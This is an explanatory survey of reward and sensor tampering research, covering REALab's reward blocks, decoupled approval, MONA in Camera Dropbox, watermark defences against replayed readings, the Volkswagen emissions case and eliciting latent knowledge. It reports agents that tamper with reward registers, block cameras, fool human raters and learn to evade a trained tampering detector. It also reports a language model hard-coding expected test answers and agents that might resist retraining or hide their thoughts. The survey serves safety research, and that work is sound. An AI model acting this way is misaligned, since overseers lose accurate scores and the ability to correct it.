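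To remove the incentive to tamper, the agent's reward itself has to depend on its beliefs, because using beliefs only to plan isn't enough. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an agent that plans using beliefs but can also rewire its reward to a value higher than any genuine reward. Rewiring is the agent's best action whatever it believes, even if it plans from its full history.

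*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of reward. It divides a task into stages, assigns a reward to each move between them, and weights each reward by how likely the agent thinks it is that the move happened. Suppose delivering a diamond earns 1. The agent is 80 per cent sure that it had not already delivered the diamond, and 90 per cent sure that its latest action would have delivered it. Its reward is 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.72. The method is for sensors that make errors, not for an agent that falsifies their readings, but it shows how a reward function can use beliefs when designers know what each number means.

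That knowledge is one condition for belief-based rewards to work. If the reward function interprets some belief states incorrectly, an agent can earn reward by getting into those states. The numbers that represent a belief can also change meaning. Suppose a predictive model represents "90 per cent sure that the diamond is in the goal area" as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still used the first number would reward the agent for keeping the diamond out of the goal area.

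An agent that plans for such a change has a reason to preserve its predictive model, since a later version of itself with a different model might work against its current aims. It could therefore resist training that would make its beliefs more accurate. It could also preserve its aims by making sure the reward function changes along with the model. Everitt and colleagues remove the incentive in the same way as before, by having the agent plan as though its current predictive model will choose all its future actions. The agent then sees no way to gain reward by influencing a later model. This requires a fixed reward function and a private predictive model.

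The other condition is that observations sometimes reveal progress on the task. The gridworld meets it because the lens starts clear and the agent can clear it again by trying to add a fifth fake. To predict the view after the lens is cleared, a model has to track the real diamond. If the lens had been covered from the start and could never be cleared, a model could predict the view without any information about the diamond.

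Language models can write down their beliefs, which makes those beliefs easier to inspect. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) rewards a model for written claims that match the state of its environment. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) has agents state their beliefs in writing before each action and scores each statement against the exact probabilities implied by what they have seen. Rewarding these statements alone did not teach agents when to continue and when to answer, so accurate written beliefs do not guarantee sensible actions. Both methods also need a known correct answer during training, but outside a game or simulator, designers often turn to the agent's beliefs because they have no such answer.

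An earlier design doesn't require anyone to read the agent's beliefs about its sensors. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess agent that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and could alter its sensor to report 1 every time. The paper proposes an agent that treats reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. For each state it might reach, this agent forecasts both the reward it will receive and the reward the state would deserve, and it may take an action only if the two forecasts agree. If it is certain that an altered sensor will report 1 but thinks the position has only a 50 per cent chance of being a win, it isn't allowed to alter the sensor.

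The rule permits ordinary learning. Seeing milk in a fridge should make someone believe it's there, but deciding to look shouldn't. The designers don't have to list every form of tampering, but they do have to supply initial beliefs about the true utility function that make the forecasts agree when the sensors work properly. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this robustly. Their analysis covers one action followed by one reward.

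### When a person gives the score

Both remedies are hard to apply when human raters give the reward. A history-based reward would require raters to follow everything a system saw and did, and to recognise good work. A belief-based reward is difficult because a rater's score depends on the rater's beliefs, not the system's.

Showing raters what the system believes may help, but it doesn't remove the incentive to mislead them. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues apply the path test to human feedback. A person has to observe a system's behaviour before rating it, so the person's preferences lie on a path from behaviour to feedback. A helper AI that points out errors leaves this path in place and gives the system another observer to deceive. Tools that interpret the system's internal workings may help people notice a plan to deceive them, but also give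 the system an incentive to disguise its thoughts. Showing people the system's beliefs also causes a problem for Everitt and colleagues' proof, because beliefs that people read and act on are no longer private.

Ward and colleagues suggest changing the system's objective to a path-specific one, which gives no credit for effects that pass through the user's preferences. A content recommender would then have no reason to change users' tastes, or to stop them from developing new ones. Designers would need a causal model of how recommendations affect users' tastes, and the recommender could still create echo chambers by accident.

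Scoring a system on what happens to a person, rather than on a report, still relies on a sensor that must be protected from tampering. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, trained networks in small simulated worlds where people ask for water, and defined harm by what happened to the recipient. The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. But the method still needs a "witness", which may be a sensor or another network, to make the recipient's condition visible. Balogh used trials with falsified witnesses to help identify what the method depends on.

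*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) comes closer to a belief-based reward for people. It models what an evaluator believed had happened and applies the rating to that event. Its example is an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave good ratings when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped the ball. If designers know about this mistake, they can treat the rating as approval of grasping rather than hovering.

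Suppose an evaluator gives a video a score of 1, believing that the hand is near the ball and has grasped it. If w₁ is the value of being near the ball and w₂ the value of grasping it, then w₁ + w₂ = 1. This score alone doesn't determine either value. If the evaluator gives 0 to another video in which they can see that the hand is only near the ball, then w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. The designers can now score the first video at 0, because the hand was only hovering near the ball, even though the evaluator gave it 1.

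More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the uncertainty disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all the observations cover the combinations of features that can occur. The basic method assumes that designers know everything about how the evaluator forms a judgment except the values being inferred. Lang and Forré relax this assumption, requiring only a model flexible enough to represent the evaluator's true beliefs. They propose building one from large AI models but do not test the proposal. Their analysis treats the evaluator's values as fixed, so it does not cover a system that changes what its users want.

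## How engineers protect sensors from the party being measured

The remedies described so far change an agent's reward or how it plans. Engineers who guard a factory or check a car's exhaust can't change the motives of the party they're measuring, so they protect the sensors instead.

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) divides physical tamperproofing into three kinds. Tamper evidence leaves a trace that an inspector can find afterwards, such as a broken seal. Tamper resistance makes interference difficult and expensive, as the walls of a bank safe do. Tamper detection uses sensors to notice interference as it happens and trigger a response, such as erasing secret keys.

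A tamper detector built for a desktop computer uses two antennas inside the case to measure how radio waves travel between them. It compares each measurement with a reference recorded when the case was intact. Even a needle 0.3 mm thick can change the signal, but so can the computer's own fan. With the fan off, the detector missed about 24 per cent of needle insertions and gave no false alarms. With the fan on, 83 per cent of checks on an untouched computer set off the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold stopped the false alarms, but the detector then missed 77 per cent of the needles.

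A panel of 64 adjustable reflectors inside the case solved most of this problem. With the reflectors tuned to reduce the fan's effect, the detector missed 23 per cent of the needles and gave no false alarms while the fan ran. Keeping the reflectors' settings secret also helps against an attacker who tries to cancel the change a needle makes to the signal, because that change depends on the settings.

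### Replayed readings in industrial control

Stuxnet, a piece of malware discovered in 2010, attacked the controllers of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. One version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the centrifuges, so operators and automatic alarms kept receiving normal readings. The damage is uncertain, since Langner (2013) notes in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems reported at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause. In *TRUST Security Seminar*, the control engineer Bruno Sinopoli compares this kind of attack to intruders replaying old security video while they work.

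A plant's usual alarm compares each reading with a model's forecast. A large difference, or residual, suggests a fault. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, explain why this often fails when an attacker replays old readings. When a plant runs steadily, the statistics of its readings stay the same, so old readings fit the model as well as new ones would.

New readings can also be plausible but false. *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* (Medici, LaValle and Sakçak, 2025) describes a robot that works out its position from the strength of signals from three towers. Someone who controls the towers can lead the robot to the wrong place while its position estimate stays consistent with its model and shows it arriving at its goal.

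*Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, by Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, reviews a defence against replay attacks that Yilin Mo and Sinopoli proposed in 2009. The controller adds a small, secret random signal, called a watermark, to its commands. The plant responds to the signal, so genuine readings carry its effect.

*On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) gives a short version of the test. For a single measured quantity, such as the water level in a tank, the residual is

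rₜ₊₁ = zₜ₊₁ − a zₜ − b(uₜ + eₜ).

Here zₜ is the reading at time t, uₜ is the ordinary command and eₜ is the secret signal. The number a is how much of the current level carries over to the next step, and b is how strongly a command changes the level.

If the readings are genuine, the forecast already includes the effect of the secret signal, and the residual is just noise. Replayed readings contain the effect of an old secret signal instead. If the ordinary command depends only on the latest reading, the other terms cancel, leaving

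residual = b × (old signal − current signal) + noise.

The residual now tends to be low when the current signal is high. Suppose that b is 1, the signal's variance is 1 and the noise's variance is 4. A replay raises the residual's variance from 4 to 6 and lowers the average product of the residual and the current signal from 0 to −1. One reading is very little evidence because the noise is larger than the signal, but the pattern becomes clear over a few hundred readings.

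The attacker can read and replace every measurement, but only the operator knows the current signal. Weerakkody and colleagues compare the signal to a nonce, a random number that security protocols use to prove that a message is fresh.

The signal used in this defence disturbs the plant, and a larger signal is easier to detect but disturbs it more. In one of Weerakkody and colleagues' simulations of four connected water tanks, the signal raised the standard measure of control cost by 30 per cent.

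Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra (2022), in *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS*, tested physical watermarking on a small-scale water distribution network with six consumer tanks. They varied the valve openings randomly between 25 and 45 per cent, because changes outside that range had little effect on the flow. When the detector used 250 readings at a time, it caught every replay at five tanks and about 71 per cent at the sixth. With 10 readings, it caught between 53 and 88 per cent, depending on the tank.

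Attacks by Stuxnet's successors might be harder to detect than the one in this test. The replayed recordings were made during normal operation without the secret signal, and the detector looked for the signal's general statistical pattern. Ahmed and colleagues did not test recordings made while the signal was running, which would contain that pattern. They also note that holding each random valve position for longer saves energy but gives an attacker more time to learn the signal.

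Attackers who understand the plant are harder to catch. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernan, De Cicco and Garcia-Alfaro, 2016) shows that Mo and Sinopoli's detector fails against an attacker who can infer the plant's model. Weerakkody and colleagues write that an attacker who knows both the model and the commands can simulate convincing readings, and that some model-based attacks succeed even when the commands are secret.

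One proposed defense attaches an extra system to the plant, with its own sensors and with properties that keep changing in a secret random sequence. An attacker must then fake the extra readings too. In simulation, the detector easily caught an attacker who knew only the statistics behind the sequence, but it missed one who knew the sequence itself.

### Emissions tests and falsified reports

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming diesel engines to turn on their full emissions controls only during testing. Research involving the International Council on Clean Transportation had found nitrogen oxide emissions up to 35 times the US standard.

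The car's software detected the test and broke the link between the test result and the car's ordinary emissions, without anyone needing to alter the laboratory's instruments. Better seals on the instruments would not have helped, because they correctly measured the exhaust the car produced during the test. This is clearly specification gaming, and it is a borderline case of tampering because the software broke that link.

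Portable measuring equipment that travels with the car addresses the problem more directly. In 2016, the European Commission made it part of the approval process for new light vehicles. The inspector controls the instrument and has physical access to the car, so the test can take place in ordinary driving. A manufacturer can still try to recognise the test, but has fewer fixed conditions to look for.

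Vehicles also report on themselves through onboard diagnostic systems, and someone may falsify those reports. Guo, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Binary Identification under Data Tampering and Non-Persistent Excitation*, examine reports that show only whether a vehicle exceeds the emissions limit. They insert signals whose true content the receiving centre already knows and count how many arrive changed.

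Let p be the probability that an "over the limit" report arrives as "within the limit", and q the probability of the opposite change. If a fraction f of the true reports are over the limit, the fraction that arrives saying so is

q + (1 − p − q)f.

Suppose the centre inserts 200 known reports of each kind. If 60 of the "over" reports and 20 of the "within" reports arrive changed, p is about 0.3 and q about 0.1. If 28 per cent of the real reports arrive as "over", the true figure is about (0.28 − 0.1)/0.6, or 30 per cent.

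The calculation fails when p + q = 1. If the attacker changes half the reports of each kind, for example, the reports are no more informative than coin tosses. An attacker who changes nearly all of them is less of a problem, because the centre can learn to interpret each report as its opposite. In simulations, the method still converged on the right answer when p was 0.8 and q was 0.9.

The regulator keeps secret which signals are the known ones. An attacker who could identify them could leave them alone and falsify the rest, and the centre would estimate that nobody was cheating. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest varying where the known signals appear.

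Their vehicle study used more than 140,000 records from over 100 heavy diesel vehicles in Hefei, China, but it simulated the falsification. The methods that performed best also received the falsification rates in advance, so the study doesn't show that inserted signals would reveal real fraud. This method wouldn't have caught Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently during tests, because known signals can only reveal changes made after they enter the reporting channel.

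### A second detector for nuclear inspections

An inspector may use a radiation detector to check that a country has not secretly removed nuclear material. Once the detector has been out of the inspector's hands, its readings may no longer be trustworthy. An earlier method ran the detector through a random sequence of settings before it left the laboratory and repeated the sequence later. A change in the results could mean that someone had altered the detector.

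The original measurements can't cover a test that the inspector thinks of afterwards. Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026), in *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, instead compare the detector with a "golden copy", a similar unit that has stayed in the inspector's laboratory, where the inspector controls physical access to it. Both units go through the same random settings while measuring the same kind of source.

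Each measurement is a spectrum, which counts the gamma rays detected in each band of energy. For counts x and y in the same band, the comparison calculates

(x − y)²/(x + y)

and averages the result over all bands. With identical detectors and only random variation in the counts, the average should be about 1. Counts of 100 and 110 contribute about 0.5, whereas counts of 100 and 150 contribute 10.

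Li and colleagues tested three sodium iodide detectors from two manufacturers, taking 100 spectra of 30 seconds in each sequence. To demonstrate tampering, they used software that sometimes duplicated counts, which could hide the removal of half of a radioactive source. The software was active only on certain dates, so they included the detector's clock among the settings they randomized.

Ordinary differences between the units made a fixed alarm threshold unreliable, because comparisons without active tampering mostly scored between about 3 and 15. The tampered measurements still stood out when Li and colleagues plotted the scores against the detector's pulse-width setting. The tampering was visible even in comparisons between units from different manufacturers, one of them dating from 1985 or earlier.

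The evidence is promising but covers only three detectors and one kind of tampering, which the researchers identified by eye. They did not measure how well the method finds smaller changes. Differences in temperature or other conditions between the two sites could also cause false alarms. An unusual result may mean the detector is damaged rather than tampered with.

### When the other party learns

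These defences assume that the other party has limited knowledge and can't practise against the detector indefinitely. Training may give an AI agent that practice. If an alarm lowers the agent's reward, training strengthens honest work, but it also strengthens any tampering that the alarm misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one tampering attempt in a thousand escapes detection. A saboteur who tries once will almost certainly fail, but an agent that makes 5,000 independent attempts during training has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The reward for that success then makes the agent more likely to use the same method again.

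Changing the secret between attempts prevents the agent from memorising it. However, the agent may also learn how its environment works, and an attacker with that knowledge can defeat Mo and Sinopoli's detector. Secrecy is also harder because an AI agent is often the controller itself, whereas in a factory the controller is trusted and only the sensor readings are suspect. A separate component would therefore have to add the random signal after the agent had chosen its command, and the agent might still infer the signal from its effects.

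A human evaluator creates a different problem, because there is no reliable model of what a person would have said without the agent's influence. Designers can give raters some answers of known quality, much as Guo and colleagues insert known reports, and estimate how often the raters make mistakes. But this works only if raters make similar mistakes on answers that nobody can check. It also doesn't detect the personal assistant that gets its user addicted to games, because the user's ratings are sincere and unaltered.

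Most of the defences also need a trustworthy starting point. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues record their reference measurement in a trusted place, and Li and colleagues need an untouched detector. Liu and colleagues use a method that learns the plant's normal behaviour from data, and they assume that nobody attacks the plant during that period. If an agent has influenced the measurements since its training began, the designers may record tampered readings as normal. When people can't check the work independently, they may also have no second instrument for comparison, which is one reason researchers have looked for signs of tampering in a model's internal states.

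## Reinforcement learning agents that fool a camera

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by asking people which of two videos showed better behaviour. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives this as an example of agents that trick their evaluators. Lang and Forré used the same experiment to show why designers should model what an evaluator believes.

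In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare clips one or two seconds long, which typically took them three to five seconds per comparison. The method was an early form of RLHF and used a neural network as the reward model. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

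In this method, the network can be wrong about what people prefer, or the people can be wrong about what they are seeing. New comparisons during training help with the network's mistakes. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies became extremely long. People can mark such rallies down when they see them, but they will probably prefer the false grasp again if they are shown it again. Because someone had noticed the trick, OpenAI was able to fix the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that evaluators could judge depth.

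This unplanned opportunity arose because people were judging a three-dimensional task from a flat picture. The agent learned a hand position that looked like a grasp and did not alter the camera, so the case is better described as specification gaming. Blocking part of the view does come close to tampering, however. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often this happened.

### A reward stored in blocks

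DeepMind researchers later built environments to study tampering. In REALab, a platform that Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, an agent moves around a simulated 3D room. Its reward is stored only in that room, in a "register" made of two blocks, and the register's value is the distance between them along one axis. A supervising program sets the reward by moving one of them, the offset block, but the agent can push, carry or throw either block.

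Moving the base block keeps corrupting the readings, because the program always positions the offset block relative to where the base block started. Suppose the base block starts at 0 and the agent moves it to −20. When the program awards 1 by putting the offset block at 1, the agent reads a reward of 21. If the program awards 0 at the next step, the agent still reads 20. Moving the offset block corrupts only one reading, because the program then repositions it.

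In the main task, small apples scattered around a room are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10, and standing on a sensor opens the door. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should gather the small ones first. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of agent on this task. They counted an episode as tampering if the reward the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the reward the program had set.

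An agent can also knock a block by accident, and Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell accidents from active tampering. They recommend comparing the agent with a baseline. The baseline here, an agent trained on the true reward, gained nothing from moving the blocks but still exceeded the threshold in 6 per cent of episodes.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
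|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard, trained on the reward in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradients) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradients) | 6% | 13.7 |

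The standard agent went straight to the blocks, carried them away and ignored the apples. Its tampering rate varied by about 20 per cent between training runs, but its true score was far below the baseline's.

The detector in the table is a neural network that Uesato and colleagues trained on labelled examples of tampering. When they tested it on a standard agent it had not seen, it caught every episode with tampering. They then used it to train a new agent, subtracting a penalty for suspected tampering and ending the episode when the estimated probability of tampering passed 0.5. The new agent eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time. It tampered without ending the episode 46 per cent of the time. A detector that works well on existing agents may therefore fail on an agent trained against it.

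### Asking about a different action

The agents in the last four rows of the table learn from approval. A supervisor scores each action by how good it seems for the whole task, including its later consequences, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected approval. It has no reason to walk across the room to reach the blocks. But if its route to the apples passes a block, the agent picks up the block, because doing so immediately raises the approval it reads. This kind of approval may be enough to prevent tampering when the opportunities to tamper are far from the route to the goal.

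Decoupled approval also removes the reward for tampering with a nearby block. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and it learns only from the answer. Let δ(s, k) be the approval that action k deserves in situation s, and let c(s′) be the amount that any tampering adds in the situation s′ that follows. The agent reads

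δ(s, k) + c(s′).

The added amount depends on the action the agent took, not the action it asked about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that picking up an apple deserves an approval of 1 and carrying a block deserves 0, but carrying the block adds 20 to any approval that arrives at the time. An agent scored on the action it takes receives 1 for the apple and 20 for the block. A decoupled agent that takes each action half the time, regardless of which one it asks about, receives an average of 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 when it asks about the apple and 0 + 0.5 × 20 = 10 when it asks about the block. The apple stays ahead by 1 however much carrying the block adds.

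Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering does not change the average training update in the policy-gradient version. They also prove that an agent using a simple version of Q-learning converges on the action the supervisor prefers, provided the algorithm corrects for how often the agent requests feedback on each action. Without this correction, the REALab agent's tampering rate rose from 12 to 19 per cent, although the supervisor's scoring was unchanged.

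Both proofs assume that tampering adds the same amount to the answer whatever the question. This assumption fails for actions that improve only their own ratings. For example, a personal assistant might persuade its user that being persuaded is good for them. The robot hand's false grasp also breaks the assumption, because the evaluators' error raised the score of that particular behaviour. Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings, and note that it does not strictly hold in REALab. The low tampering rates there suggest that the method can still work when the assumption does not hold exactly.

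In these experiments, a neural network trained in advance on the true reward gave approval in place of a human supervisor. A human would have a harder job, because they would have to judge actions that the agent never carried out. The agents also trained for roughly 100 million steps, far too many for a person to score individually.

### Two boxes, a hole and a camera

Camera Dropbox needs much less computing power, so researchers can vary how far ahead an agent looks. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) adapted it from a toy problem that Stuart Armstrong published in 2015. In most of the experiments, an agent and two boxes are on a four-by-four board with a hole in the bottom-left corner. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row points along that row towards the hole.

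The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every box that goes in and loses 0.01 for every step. The episode ends when the camera sees a box enter the hole, so an agent that doesn't block the camera can score only once. But if the agent first pushes one box into the bottom row, that box blocks the camera's view, and the agent can push the other box into the hole without ending the episode. It can then push the blocking box in for a second reward.

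This camera enforces the limit of one box, and the agent tampers with it to get past that limit. The cleaning robot's camera instead determines whether a point is deserved. Suppose one box takes 5 steps and the trick takes 15. The agent scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 without tampering and 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 with it. The step penalty can't remove the advantage of tampering, because an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the penalty is at most 0.50. By the designers' own measure, the second box is worth −1 and cancels the first.

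The researchers built the chance to tamper into both environments. Camera Dropbox had a box that the agent could move into the camera's line of sight, and REALab stored the reward in blocks that the agent could carry. These experiments show that ordinary training can find and strengthen tampering without any instruction to tamper, and they let researchers compare training methods given the same opportunity. They can't show how often such opportunities arise elsewhere, or how hard an agent would have to search for them. Moving blocks in REALab also earned far more reward than the apples were worth, which made tampering unusually attractive.

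### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Blocking the camera brings the agent no immediate reward, but it leads to reward several steps later. An agent learns to do it because training gives early actions credit for later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues propose removing that credit with a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i that maximises the expected value of

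rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T,

where r is the reward at each step and T is the last step. (Later rewards may count for less.) MONA maximises only

rᴵᵢ + rᴬᵢ.

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn multi-step plans, as long as the overseer can see why each step is useful.

Suppose the agent can push a box either towards the hole or in front of the camera, with a penalty of 0.01 for either push. An overseer who has the intended solution in mind might value the position after the push towards the hole at 0.96 and the position after the other push at 0.90, since the latter is further from finishing. After subtracting the penalty, the agent compares 0.95 with 0.89 and pushes the box towards the hole. The comparison doesn't include the extra point it could score by blocking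 the camera.

The overseer doesn't need to know about the trick, but must base approval on a forecast of how useful an action will be rather than on what happened afterward. An overseer who let the agent finish and then approved whichever early moves had led to a high score would approve of blocking the camera. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options for deciding approval. The most cautious overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer complete the task. A less cautious one estimates how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching what the agent does next. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might foresee that a trick will earn a high score and bid up its approval without mentioning the trick. If the overseer plays out the whole task and uses the actual rewards, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

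In Theorem 3.1, Farquhar and colleagues state the difference between the methods using a causal influence diagram, the kind of map of causes and rewards that Everitt and colleagues used for the fake diamonds. Let sᵢ be the state that action aᵢ produces. Under the theorem, an ordinary agent choosing aᵢ has an incentive to control sᵢ and every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only sᵢ, its immediate reward and its approval.

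The proof follows the arrows. For an ordinary agent, a path

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → rⱼ

leads from the action to every later reward, and all of those rewards count towards its objective. For a MONA agent, the same physical connections exist, but later rewards are not part of the objective for aᵢ and nothing downstream of them is either. The only paths that count are aᵢ → sᵢ → rᴵᵢ and aᵢ → sᵢ → rᴬᵢ.

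The theorem doesn't guarantee that a MONA agent will never carry out a multi-step trick. Each step might happen to look good to the overseer. An agent might also have aims of its own and reason about how to commit its future self to them, even though training didn't reward it for doing so. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah regard this as a reasonable concern but not an inevitable outcome.

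### Looking further ahead

To test MONA in Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues first solved the game under the designers' scoring, in which a second box counts against the agent. They used the value of each position under that solution as the approval. They varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps of reward the agent considers, from 1 to the full 50. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon of 50 is close to ordinary reinforcement learning with approval added.

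With accurate approval and a horizon of 1, the agent pushed one box into the hole and left the camera alone. As the horizon grew, agents became more likely to block the camera, because they were planning far enough ahead to include the second point.

Farquhar and colleagues simulated a less reliable overseer by adding random errors to the approval. Agents with a horizon of 1 then did the intended task less consistently, and doing it well required a longer horizon. Even with large errors, agents at some horizon performed strongly without blocking the camera. In practice, designers would have to find that horizon without knowing how many steps the trick takes.

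The researchers also removed the approval. An agent with a short horizon then often failed to push in any box, because it had no guidance on which way to go until a box was almost at the hole. A longer horizon let it solve the task but also discover the trick. Agents without approval still avoided the trick better than agents with very noisy approval. This suggests that the protection against tampering comes from short-sighted training, and that good approval makes the agent competent.

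The safe range of horizons also depends on how hard it is to block the camera. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, agents had to line up one, two or three of them to block it. The more boxes they needed, the longer the horizon could be before they learned to do so. Changing the board size made little difference to the overall pattern.

These agents calculated their actions exactly from a table of positions. Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks with a common algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Across ten trials of each method, MONA on average learned the intended behaviour, while ordinary PPO learned to block the camera. To test whether approval works only by steering agents away from the trick before they discover it, the researchers started with a network that always blocked the camera. MONA trained it to stop in about as many steps as it takes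 to learn the task from scratch, so approval can also correct agents that already use the trick.

### Approval that has to be learned

Good approval is easy to obtain in Camera Dropbox because researchers can solve the game. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when a program has to learn the approval from examples. Heath first checked the original PPO comparison against the data that Farquhar and colleagues released.

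| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, released data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best of Heath's runs | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm that the released data support the published result, but they don't come from a new full-length training run. Heath did rerun the table-based version of the experiment.

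For the learned approval, Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of positions and moves. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to the trick. The approval was the first probability minus the second. None of the agents trained this way returned to frequent tampering, but most failed at the task.

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can't get one box into the hole has little chance of putting in two. That run lasted 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most configurations only once. Longer training might make these agents competent, or it might bring the tampering back. The classifiers also needed examples labelled as the trick, whereas MONA is meant for tricks that nobody has recognised.

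### What the approver can still miss

MONA removes credit for later rewards, so it can't prevent a trick that fits into a single step. Farquhar and colleagues saw this when they trained a language model to write tests and then code. In some cases the model wrote code that checked for each expected test and returned the listed answer. Designers can make steps smaller to limit what an agent can do in each one. But for a very capable agent, a step small enough to be safe might be too small to be practical, and nobody knows that limit in advance.

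By Theorem 3.1, a MONA agent also still has an incentive to control approval, so it has reason to take an action that makes a human rater expect good results even if the results will be bad. In the discussion below the blog post, a reader asked whether a computer-using agent trained this way would learn actions that look good to its judges but accomplish nothing. The reply was that occasional mistakes need not be serious. If the overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, the overseer can approve going back at the next step. Another suggestion in the reply was to show the overseer the immediate result of each action. That helps with visible errors, but the robot hand's evaluators were looking at the immediate result and still thought the hand had grasped the object.

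Relying on approval may also reduce performance. If the approval reflects an expert's expected future reward, MONA does at least as well as the expert on the measured reward, and it can do better. But ordinary reinforcement learning can discover good strategies that no overseer would have approved. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned it. Missing such moves would bring no benefit in Go, because the rules determine who has won. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend MONA for tasks where designers trust neither the final score nor their ability to spot tampering, and in 2025 they advised developers of current systems to try better monitoring first.

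## The diamond in the vault and the detection of tampering

Monitoring a system is easier if the monitor can use the system's own knowledge. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a camera will show a diamond on its pedestal an hour after a thief has taken the diamond. The model could hardly predict this without representing, somewhere in its internal calculations, that someone will tamper with the camera. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how developers could train such a model to report what it knows. The knowledge is latent because it shapes the model's predictions without appearing in them. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, and the problem is often abbreviated to ELK.

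### A vault with a camera

In the example, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owners to operate, so an AI system operates it for them. The system uses a predictor, a model that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system runs many action sequences through the predictor, and people judge the forecast videos. It then carries out the sequence whose video looks best to them.

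People can follow some of these sequences but not others, and one they can't follow might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. Training rewards the predictor only for forecasting the video. If it forecasts that the video will show the diamond, it can be correct whether the diamond is there or someone has taped a picture of it over the lens, so even a perfect predictor wouldn't warn the owners of the tampering.

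The owners could install more cameras and point them at each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because the owners would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. The researchers would rather add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. If the reporter answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the owners can reject the plan without understanding how it would fool the cameras.

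### Two reporters with the same training score

To train a reporter, people need questions that they can answer themselves. They could put a weak AI in charge of the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and reward the reporter for matching their own answers. They would then hope that the reporter keeps answering correctly when a stronger AI takes over.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. For example, the predictor might track what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator would find the diamond's position and choose the description that fits. A human simulator instead works out what a person would believe after watching the forecast video.

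| What happens | Is the diamond there? Direct translator | Is the diamond there? Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
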